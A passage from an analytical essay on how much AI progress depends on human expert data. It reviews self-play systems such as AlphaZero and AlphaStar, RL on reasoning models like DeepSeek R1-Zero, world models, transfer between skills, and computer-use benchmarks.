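This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Mertens and colleagues use the usual formula for compute, which multiplies parameters by training tokens. A company that raises both equally gets a 5,000-fold increase in compute from about 70 times the parameters and 70 times the data, so much of the measured effect of compute could come from more text. Their regression counts better data as part of the developer's own advantage, which made little difference at the frontier. But if every leading lab bought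 similar expert data from the same sellers, its effect would show up as shared progress instead. And if the labs with the most compute also bought the best data, the regression would attribute some of the data's effect to compute.

The study also ends just before the period that matters most for Patel's argument. It leaves out reasoning models, which developers train heavily with RL, and misses most of the growth in spending on environments. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, though only a very large error would change the result. If the estimate were ten times too high, compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 units.

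Compute matters much less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains 14%, while nearly half is specific to the individual model. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. The model at the end of that trend is Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. It looks extremely efficient partly because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

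Work on data can also save a lot of compute. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites six- to ninefold efficiency gains from selecting, filtering and generating data. On Mertens and colleagues' scale, those gains would be worth 0.6 to 0.75 units, about as much as all the shared progress in the table but only a quarter of the effect of compute.

So followers could be close behind even if compute drives progress at the frontier. The leader pays for a very large training run, and followers then use its answers, published methods and better data to reach a similar level with less compute. A four-month lag is therefore weak evidence of how fast the leader can improve, since the leader has no stronger model to copy.

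## Can a model learn a skill from few human examples, or none?

A company with the best model has no better model to copy, so its model has to learn new skills from people or from practice. Board games provided the first good evidence that practice alone can be enough.

### Go, with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go, started by imitating people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. The network then practiced against earlier versions of itself, after which it won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

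The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves, played about five million games against itself, and beat the earlier AlphaGo 100–0, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and lost none. It had also found the 12 most popular human openings on its own.

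Given a position, AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses these suggestions to simulate 800 continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network first suggested. Training then adjusts the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search's results and to better predict who won the game, which improves later searches.

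This works because the programmers gave AlphaZero the rules, so it could calculate the result of any move in a fraction of a millisecond and determine who had won. Playing against itself also avoids the problem of a zero pass rate. A beginner who plays Stockfish loses every game and has no successes to learn from, but when two equally bad players meet, one of them usually wins. Leaving draws aside, half of AlphaZero's attempts succeeded from the first game onwards.

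AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it needed a lot of computing, including 5,000 chips just to play the training games. It also needed a new network, trained from scratch, for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Why StarCraft needed human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, returned to using human examples. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of practice against a league of other versions of itself, it was better than 99.8%.

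Like chess, StarCraft has fixed rules, a clear winner and software that can run thousands of games at once. But players can't see most of what their opponent is doing, which makes it hard to search ahead as AlphaZero did. An agent also has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go, and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game.

Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. The first time it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so training discourages aircraft long before the agent can get good at them. Imitating people who already use aircraft well gets the agent past this stage.

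Vinyals and colleagues used a simplified test, with one map and less training, to measure how much the human games mattered. They rated players on the Elo scale, where a player that did nothing scored 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scored 418.

| How the agent used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
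| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points when the agent was free to drift away from human play, but several hundred when it was kept close to human play. So the recordings gave the agent a good start and also kept its play varied while it practised. Similarly, the earlier AlphaGo's search worked better with suggestions from the network that imitated people than from the stronger network that had practised against itself, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

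Human games were still a tiny share of the experience. At ten minutes each, the 971,000 games add up to about 18 years of play, compared with roughly 13,000 years of the agents' own practice. DeepMind also didn't have to hire the players, because the recordings were already public.

### Reasoning without worked solutions

A pretrained language model, much like AlphaStar after its imitation stage, has learned many human ways of doing things. The question is whether it also needs experts to show it how to do a particular task well.

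DeepSeek tested this with R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The company took a model straight from pretraining and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a simple format. The model made 16 attempts at each question, about 5.3 million in all, and saw no worked solutions during this stage.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each problem several times and took the most common answer, it reached 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. It learned to write longer solutions, check them, and try another approach when one failed.

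The starting rate of 15.6% is well above the minimum that RL needs. DeepSeek says this is because the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to buy demonstrations of mathematical reasoning, but the model had seen some during pretraining.

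DeepSeek did add examples for the finished model, R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. It collected a few thousand by taking R1-Zero's own solutions, keeping the correct and legible ones, and having another model tidy them up. A model trained on these examples, but not yet put through large-scale RL, followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% against 46.6% on one test. On AIME it scored 59.0%, well above the original 15.6% but below R1-Zero. After more training, R1 reached 79.8%, barely better than R1-Zero. The examples taught the skill quickly, but their lasting benefit was to make the model's reasoning easier to read and the model easier to direct.

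The same approach did not work for everything. DeepSeek had no reliable grader for tasks such as writing, so it used human-annotated examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps. In software engineering, each attempt took so long to test that DeepSeek did little RL, and R1 was not much better than the company's previous model. The weakest claim about human input predicts both problems. The software problem was temporary, since DeepSeek later used much more RL on coding tasks and its models improved a great deal.

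### Problems that a model sets for itself

R1-Zero still needed people to write the questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that need too. Its model writes a short program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then sees two of the three parts and has to work out the third. It might predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The interpreter checks every answer.

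The model also needs a reason to set itself useful problems. Zhao and colleagues had it try each new problem several times, and rewarded it for the problem as follows, where r is the pass rate:

reward for setting the problem = 1 − r, or zero if r is 0 or 1

A problem the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. Impossible and trivial problems earn nothing. The formula pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve, so people don't have to choose tasks of the right difficulty.

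Two models with 7 billion parameters practised only on code, yet improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points across a set of mathematics tests. Averaged over coding and mathematics, they scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had trained on tens of thousands of human-curated problems. Larger models gained more, with versions of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall.

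The "zero" in the title excludes pretraining, and the type of pretraining affected the results. The model pretrained on more code started 3.6 points behind the other in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The method also relies on the interpreter, which can run any program the model generates and always gives the correct output.

### A thousand examples, one example, or random rewards

Other experiments used very little human material. In early 2025, the LIMO and s1 projects fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800 and 1,000 worked solutions, respectively. Both models then solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems. Other reasoning models had written most of the training solutions, so both projects were partly distillation.

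Later that year, Wang and colleagues ran RL on a single mathematics problem. The model made many attempts at it, and its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Only 8.6 points of that 37.6-point gain went beyond learning to present answers in the expected format.

Random rewards give an even stronger reason for caution. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were right, its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this research, describes three competing explanations:

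- RL algorithms usually limit how much one update can change a model. With random rewards, this limit may favour whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to suit Qwen.
- Qwen may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, whereas a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%.
- The effect may depend on how strong the model already is. Some researchers argue that the update limit is too weak to explain the gains, and have found gains in models from other families too.

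*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but had little effect on a Llama model or made it worse. A version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions gained very little. The original model's starting score was probably too low, because the test's question format didn't suit it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are. It found no overlap between its own training data and Qwen's listed sources, so it doubts that memorisation explains its results.

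*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. Researchers gave OLMo, Qwen and Llama models random tokens instead of mathematics problems and decided the rewards by coin toss. In all three model families, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the tokens nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the useful behaviour must have come from the models themselves.

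When a few examples improve a model a lot, they may have helped it use what it learned in pretraining rather than taught it the skill. If so, a company can use a few examples to improve its model cheaply in mathematics, where the model already has the skill. Even a thousand examples may help less in a specialised field that barely appears in the pretraining text, because the model may have learned little for them to bring out.

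### Mathematics that nobody had done

In 2026, OpenAI's models began to solve mathematical problems that no person had solved. In October, for example, they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models could not have memorised a solution or been given one by experts, because nobody had one.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay for OpenAI, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that its researchers had been testing models on open problems for more than a year when they switched to a better base model. Answers to questions that some of them had long thought about then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. The new model's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 0.76 on OpenAI's own code.

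Pachocki thinks prompting, fine-tuning and RL draw out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. If so, getting better at prediction in general can bring new skills that nobody aimed for, and waiting for a stronger base model, as discussed earlier, might be enough. The timing of the upgrade fits this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't said what else changed with it, or how much mathematics it had paid experts to write. If the new model also trained on better mathematical data, the experts deserve some of the credit.

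The models had plenty of other human help. They had been trained on much of the mathematics written over the centuries, and people had posed the problems. Published proofs, like the bankers' finished workbooks, leave out the failed attempts, but human mathematicians learn from the same record. In a reply to Patel in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a Hacker News user called orbital-decay argues that a person's ability to learn new mathematics depends on what earlier generations worked out, and that a caveman with the same brain would find it much harder.

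Proofs are also unusually easy to grade. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check a proof even if nobody understands how the model found it. OpenAI had the local smoothing proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, the day after its model found it. People still need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is far less work than finding a proof. By contrast, a company might need years to find out whether a plan to enter a new market was any good.

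So models can go well beyond the examples people have given them in a field, such as mathematics, that has both a huge written record and a reliable way to grade answers. Most jobs have at most one of these.

### Practice inside a learned simulator

Many tasks have no fast simulator like the one AlphaZero had. A model can instead learn to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, then practise on those predictions. Researchers call this learned predictor a world model.

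EfficientZero V2, from 2024, uses a world model to plan ahead in Atari video games and reuses past experience to learn more from it. It was limited to 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play, and had no human demonstrations. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43.

It still did badly on some games where rewards are rare and come only after a long series of correct moves. A world model helps an agent learn more from its experience, but it gives no information about a reward the agent has never come across. People find such games easier because they already know that keys open doors, as the experiment by Dubey and colleagues showed.

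Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The agent then practised entirely inside that simulator and became the first to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions, without practising in the real game. It also did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

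The team then kept all the video but included mouse and keyboard records for only 100 hours of it. The simulator still learned most of what the fully labelled version had learned about how actions change the game. This tested only prediction, so it doesn't show that 100 labelled hours are enough to get diamonds. But the result suggests an answer to McIntyre's doubt about whether footage of experts at work is useful. A model might learn how a task normally unfolds from a lot of cheap video, and need detailed records for only a small part of it. Office work is more varied than Minecraft, though, and nobody has yet built a world model that covers it.

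Human recordings and live practice can also partly replace each other. An earlier version, DreamerV3, obtained diamonds without human recordings, but it had to practise in the real game.

Byrnes argues that a count of how much practice a system needs should include the practice it simulates internally. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the other 40 million internally, those 40 million would still be important for understanding how it learns. This is a good objection to the claim that such systems show machines now learn like people. It matters less for how much expert help AI needs, because simulated practice uses computing power but none of an expert's time.

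### Learning from the manual

All of these systems learn by changing their weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel's comparison with an adult who doesn't need 100 professors is also about this kind of learning. Orbital-decay replies that the adult has already been educated, so the fair comparison is with what a trained model can learn within a session, where a few samples, or even one, can be enough. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* similarly accepts the gap but says that it is "measuring the wrong loop".

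For example, a model can read the documentation for a library it has never seen and start writing working code with it, and orbital-decay says models can do the same with new programming languages. The model needs one manual, as a programmer would. An expert had to write that manual, but wrote it for people, so the model requires no extra work from experts.

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, and GPT-6 Astra still needed fewer actions than the median human player on nearly every level. Unlike Patel's comparison, this is close to a fair test, because the people could draw on a lifetime of experience and the model on its training. Astra may have practised on similar games during training, but many of the people had probably played similar games too.

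But a capable person could pick up any of these things in an afternoon. A model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar board game from one page, but playing it very well is much harder. AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess contain about 3.5 billion moves, at roughly 80 per game, which is more than any session could hold. A pretrained model should need far less experience than AlphaZero did. People don't master chess in one sitting either, but the next day they can build on what they learned, whereas a model starts afresh unless it has notes. Orbital-decay also concedes that models get worse at using their material as a session grows longer.

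Patel's comparison is therefore unfair for learning to use a new tool, and fairer for the deep expertise that people build over years. Companies still rely mostly on training for that expertise, and the cases above best show what people have to contribute to that training.

| Case | Human examples of the skill | Tasks and grading from people | Other human material |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions from online games | Rules of Go | None |
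| AlphaZero | None | Rules of each game | None |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 recorded games | The game itself | None |
| R1-Zero | None after pretraining | Questions with checkable answers | Pretraining text |
| Absolute Zero | None after pretraining | A Python interpreter | Pretraining text and code |
| LIMO and s1 | About 800 and 1,000 worked solutions, mostly by other models | Mathematics problems | Pretraining text, and whatever taught the other models |
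| RL on one example | None after pretraining | One problem and its answer | Pretraining text |
| OpenAI's mathematics results | Published proofs of other theorems, and an unknown amount of purchased data | Open problems and proof-checking software | Pretraining text |
| EfficientZero V2 | None | Atari games and their scores | None |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours of recorded play | Labels for the events to reward | None |
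| Unfamiliar software, within a session | Any examples in the manual | The user's request | The manual and pretraining text |
| ARC-AGI-3, within a session | None | The puzzle games | Pretraining text |

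## Does training on one skill improve others?

Most of the models in the experiments above were trained and tested on the same kind of task. A company that wants to automate office work also needs to know whether that training improves performance on other tasks. At Mercor's prices, hiring a separate team of experts for each of 8,000 skills would cost about $67 billion a year. If training on one skill also taught the model nine related ones, the cost would fall to a tenth. Researchers call this effect "transfer", and Patel's argument holds only if it is weak.

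Even modest transfer could undermine the strong claim about expert trajectories. If practising other tasks gets a model that has never priced an insurance policy to succeed in two or three attempts out of a hundred, RL can then raise that success rate. Someone would still have to supply the insurance tasks and a grader, but not the demonstrations.

How far a skill transfers probably depends on how similar the new task is. For a model that has learned to build a workbook for a stock-market listing, building one for a restructuring is a similar task, while drafting an employment contract is much less so. The length of the task also matters, since a model that can finish a five-hour workbook might still lose track of what it is doing in a deal that takes three months. These limits apply to trained skills, whereas a better learning algorithm would help with every skill at once.

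### A model trained only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on the same set of mathematics questions. One copy learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions that had correct final answers. The other learned by RL, with a reward for a correct final answer. The team then gave both copies 12 tests, most of them unrelated to mathematics.

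| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine (four tests) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| The same without planning (three tests) | 36.6% | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| Conversation, common sense, factual accuracy and following instructions (four tests) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

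The planning test accounts for about two thirds of the RL copy's gain on other reasoning tasks. The original model scored 10.7% on it, and every trained copy scored between 65% and 70%. One of those copies, trained to imitate solutions written without extended reasoning, had raised its mathematics average by less than five points. So the jump in planning probably has little to do with learning mathematics. The model may have learned to give its answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, RL added about 10 points on other reasoning tasks and imitation added less than one. In mathematics, RL added 26 points.

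Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in a single index:

index = (average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

A rise from 10% to 15% is a relative gain of 50%, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. Without the planning test, the RL copy's index for other reasoning tasks would fall from the published 79.6, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over, to about 15. The copy with the highest index in the experiment, 741.5, barely improved in mathematics.

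In the experiment, the copy trained by RL still improved at skills it had not practised, gaining 15 points in science and 11 in coding.

### Does imitation transfer less than practice?

Models learn from expert trajectories by imitation. If imitation transfers poorly, a company would have to buy new demonstrations for each skill. Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 existing open-weight models and found that those trained with RL consistently transferred their mathematical skill better than those trained by imitation, whatever their size or architecture.

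The researchers think imitation damages what the model already knows more than RL does. A model that imitates has to match every word of somebody else's solution, while RL only makes some of the model's own attempts more likely. In their experiment, RL mainly shifted the probabilities of words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So". Imitation also shifted the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

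Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, described a similar trade-off on Patel's podcast in September 2026. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary and partial translation of the conversation, O'Neill said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small rounds of supervised fine-tuning. RL, he said, changes the weights much less, so it preserves those abilities better but can't add much new knowledge.

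One of Huan and colleagues' measurements doesn't fit this explanation. RL shifted the model's internal activity on the conversation and instruction tests by an average of 36.9, and imitation shifted it by almost the same amount, 38.2. Yet imitation more than halved the score on those tests, so this measure of drift doesn't capture what caused the loss.

Other researchers think imitation generalises better than its reputation suggests. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generalises well if the prompts are varied and the examples include written-out reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance in other fields can fall early in training, then recover and rise above where it started, so stopping too soon can make the training look like a failure. In the same study, strong models trained on a toy arithmetic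 game learned to backtrack and did so on other tasks, while weaker models only learned to write longer answers. The study also found that the training made the models less safe.

Skills learned by imitation can transfer to other tasks, depending on what the examples contain. If this also holds for office work, a model could learn much more that is useful in other jobs from a banker's record of why a formula was wrong than from a finished workbook.

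### Is it really the mathematics that helps?

A model trained in one field can improve in a second without having learned anything specific from the first. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by varying the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems with a verifier. Gains on open-ended tasks were harder to get, because they required a reward model. These gains grew as the prompts became more open-ended, while gains from training with a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts were.

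These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and answered without extended reasoning. But if training on chat improves mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics does, then much of the apparent transfer is probably RL bringing out abilities from pretraining. Random rewards seem to have brought out such abilities in Qwen too.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of RL environments, fits this explanation. It attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, code and science to how much of each the pretraining data contains. Abstract logic, which is scarce in that data, benefits little from transfer. This suggests that transfer is least likely to replace experts in the fields where companies most need to buy data, because those fields have the least public text.

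Training on one skill can also make others worse. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that RL on mathematics helped with puzzles but often lowered coding scores. Huan and colleagues found the opposite for coding. RL on code raised scores on most other tests for a model that could already follow instructions. But a model straight from pretraining picked up such a rigid format from code that graders often couldn't find its answers to other questions. That kind of loss is probably easy to fix, since the model may still be able to answer correctly. In Absolute Zero, practice on code alone raised mathematics scores.

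### From one workplace to another

Office work is more like operating unfamiliar software than answering exam questions. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Most did better than the untrained model, even when the new environment required different knowledge and actions, but some did worse. Even those that improved did not do nearly as well as in the environment where they had trained. An online shop and a question-answering task were more similar than they seemed, because an agent has to search in both.

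The choice of training environment also affects how much transfers. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that skills transfer better when each state of the environment contains a lot of information and when the tasks require complex planning. A lab might therefore get more from one cluttered copy of a company's systems than from several tidy websites. A researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in an environment should draw on shared skills.

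### From short tasks to long ones

Some transfer to longer tasks is almost automatic, because a model that becomes more reliable at each step also finishes more long tasks, even if it has never practised one that long. Tang and colleagues trained a robot-arm model that improved in this way.

Reliability at each step isn't enough, though. *h1* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained on chains of school mathematics problems that grew longer in stages. A model that solves 90% of single problems would solve about 59% of five-problem chains if only its accuracy on single problems mattered. But success also depended on whether the model could keep using earlier results as the chain grew. Training on the chains improved both abilities, and the gains carried over to harder competition problems that nobody had divided into steps. Long tasks may require skills that short ones don't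 teach, but in this case a program could generate the longer problems from existing short ones.

In *KLong*, Sung, Zhang and Hooi (2026) used more realistic tasks. They trained an agent on research tasks built from published papers and extended its time limit in stages. The agent, which has 106 billion parameters, beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking by 11.28% on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research. It also improved at fixing software bugs and at machine-learning competitions. But it first learned from thousands of trajectories by a frontier model, so practice did not produce all of the gain. Bug fixes are also shorter than the research tasks, so the improvement there doesn't show that short practice prepares a model for long work.

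Patel doubts that training on one skill improves others. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, he quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told him that a model may do worse if it trains with short contexts and then has to work with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long tasks, but adds that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is reading too much into it, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle at once, and an agent that keeps good notes can work on a long project without holding all of it in context. Knowing what to do in the third month of a project is a different problem from handling long contexts, and *h1* and *KLong* don't test it.

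### What can frontier models tell us?

The experiments so far used models much smaller than the best ones, so they don't establish whether training on mathematics and code has improved frontier models at everything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. The change came with reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

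The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of setting. If that is the reason, the finding is some evidence against broad transfer, since writing machine-learning code is not far from what AI companies train their models to do.

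There are two reasons to be cautious about the WeirdML result. First, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Second, scores were still rising, though at a steady rate. If the labs really weren't training for WeirdML, something else they were doing was helping, whether RL in other settings or better pretraining.

One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. An interviewee thought the market for these tasks might be shrinking. That could be because labs had noticed the weaker transfer, or because the supply of problems hard enough for the models had run out.

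Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* reports that the best score on GDPval, a test of work from many professions, rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. In GDPval, a model receives documents and has to produce a new one. Understanding AI expects much slower progress on the rest of the work in these professions, because it involves other people, whose behaviour is nearly impossible to simulate. On this view, skills carry over from training to work when the training setting closely resembles the real one, as it does in programming.

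The GDPval scores don't measure how much of the improvement came from transfer. AI companies were buying large numbers of office tasks during the same period, so the models may have improved because they were trained on similar tasks.

### The companies' bet and the case for specialisation

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes the labs' plan as a research bet that training models on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will teach them to solve problems in general. For example, they would learn how to keep making progress for weeks despite mistakes and unclear instructions. A model like that could learn a new job within a session, without having been trained for it. Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether this would work even if labs increased their spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion.

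Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks models are becoming more specialised. According to The Decoder, he sees programming and advanced mathematics improving while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He argues that early models seemed general because they had learned from a broad range of text, whereas RL now improves only the fields that have clear rewards and enough data. He is only about 40% confident in this view.

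Chetan Rane of Scale AI is also sceptical. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Rane accepts that RL generalises to some extent but sees "fundamental limitations", and says models from different labs are diverging as each lab chooses what to emphasise. Scale AI sells training data and environments, so weak transfer would be good for its business. The divergence is also weak evidence against broad transfer. Two labs could each get broad benefits from RL and still end up with different strengths, because practice nearly always helps most with the task practised.

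The GDPval results count against the stronger part of Hunt's view, since they cover many professions. Huan and colleagues showed that training on one field can ruin performance in others, but they trained models only on mathematics, and a lab can avoid much of the damage by mixing in other data.

The three researchers who spoke to Patel in September 2026 were more optimistic about generalisation, though none of them took it for granted. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge describes a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but never generalises well enough to transform the world. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. Even so, according to 张, Millidge expects that nobody will spend the computing power to teach AI a long tail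 of fields it could learn in theory. If transfer were very strong, those fields would need little computing power of their own.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that the whole field depends on generalisation and that it is hard to predict when it will happen. Training on a task reliably improves performance on that task, but in Schulman's view the most important advances have often been kinds of generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect. One example is transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks that are harder to check. Schulman also said that a new model impresses people for about a month before they notice the weak spots that limit its usefulness. Both can be true, because a model may generalise to most of a job and still fail at a part that the rest depends on.

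O'Neill mentioned "horizon generalisation", meaning that practice at one task length helps at others. The pass rate for an individual skill may jump from 0.5% to 90%, but averaging over dozens of tasks, together with horizon generalisation, makes overall progress look steady. If so, benchmark scores could rise smoothly even if models learn one skill at a time.

### An experiment that could settle it

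An improvement in a skill counts as transfer only if the model didn't train on that skill. The developer can check this, but outsiders can't while the training data stays secret. For example, they don't know how many GDPval-style tasks the labs bought. Even a developer that publishes its data may have trained its model on the outputs of another company's model, which may itself have been trained on the skill.

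A lab could test this by leaving some fields, such as insurance and architecture, out of all training after pretraining, including any examples from teacher models. It would train copies of one strong pretrained model on one, ten or a hundred other fields, using the same amount of computing for each copy, then test them on the withheld fields. Another copy would get the same amount of RL on chat prompts alone, to show how much of the improvement comes from bringing out what pretraining had already taught.

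The lab should then train every copy on insurance and count how many expert-written tasks each needs to reach a professional standard, with and without demonstrations. Suppose the copy trained only on chat needs 1,000 tasks. If the copy trained on a hundred other fields needs 50, the labs are right to bet that data for some skills can largely serve the rest. If it still needs 800, and going from ten fields to a hundred made no difference, then Patel is right that each field needs its own data, although that data might consist of tasks rather than trajectories. The leading labs already have the environments to run this experiment, but none seems to have published one like it.

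## Why do computer use, driving and robotics need so much data?

To test transfer to insurance or architecture, a lab would have to build practice environments for them, which is very hard for some kinds of work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel argues that reinforcement learning needs both a checkable result and a setting that a company can copy, reset and run thousands of times, a property Patel calls "grindability". Coding has this property because a lab can put a software project with a missing feature into a container, make a thousand identical copies, and have a thousand agents attempt the feature at once.

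The copies matter because RL compares rollouts. If all the rollouts start from the same point, their scores differ only because of what the model did or chance, and running more of them averages out the chance. Suppose calling a certain kind of witness raises the probability of winning a lawsuit from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this takes about 1,600 trials with the witness and 1,600 without, even if the cases are otherwise identical. A lab can run 3,200 attempts at a short coding task in a day, but a law firm would need 3,200 lawsuits, all of them different and many lasting years.

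### Computer use

Computer use means operating ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Patel finds it odd that progress has been slow, since it is easy to check whether an order went through. Pretraining data contains less high-quality visual material than text, and video quickly fills a model's context. Patel thinks people also underrate the difficulty of repeating the same task many times on a live website. If a lab sent a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Labs therefore buy copies of websites and office programs for $20,000 to $300,000 each.

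Progress in computer use no longer looks slow, though. On OSWorld, which tests models on everyday desktop computer tasks, Claude models' scores rose from 14.9% in October 2024 to 72.5% in February 2026, according to Greverse. On a corrected version of the test, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, above the human score of 72.4% reported by gentic.news.

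OSWorld 2.0 is harder than the older test. The sample tasks in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* include filing an expense claim and filling out a student visa application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% on the older test, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists it at 35.8% on the new one. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes.

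These scores give credit for partly finished work, which makes the models look more useful than they are. An employee who has to find and finish the missing part of an expense claim may not save much time. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score that Steel.dev lists, 77.9%, but it fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. Anthropic had also modified some tasks and the grading for that run.

The rapid progress is consistent with Patel's argument. Patel expected computer use to improve a great deal once AI could build accurate copies of software, and DeepSeek's agents already build imitation business programs for training. OSWorld also runs on virtual machines that testers can reset, so it measures computer use in conditions that suit RL, unlike the live web, where sites change without warning and try to keep bots out. But the scores don't show that the copies caused the progress, because the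 same models were improving at almost everything else.

### Work that happens only once

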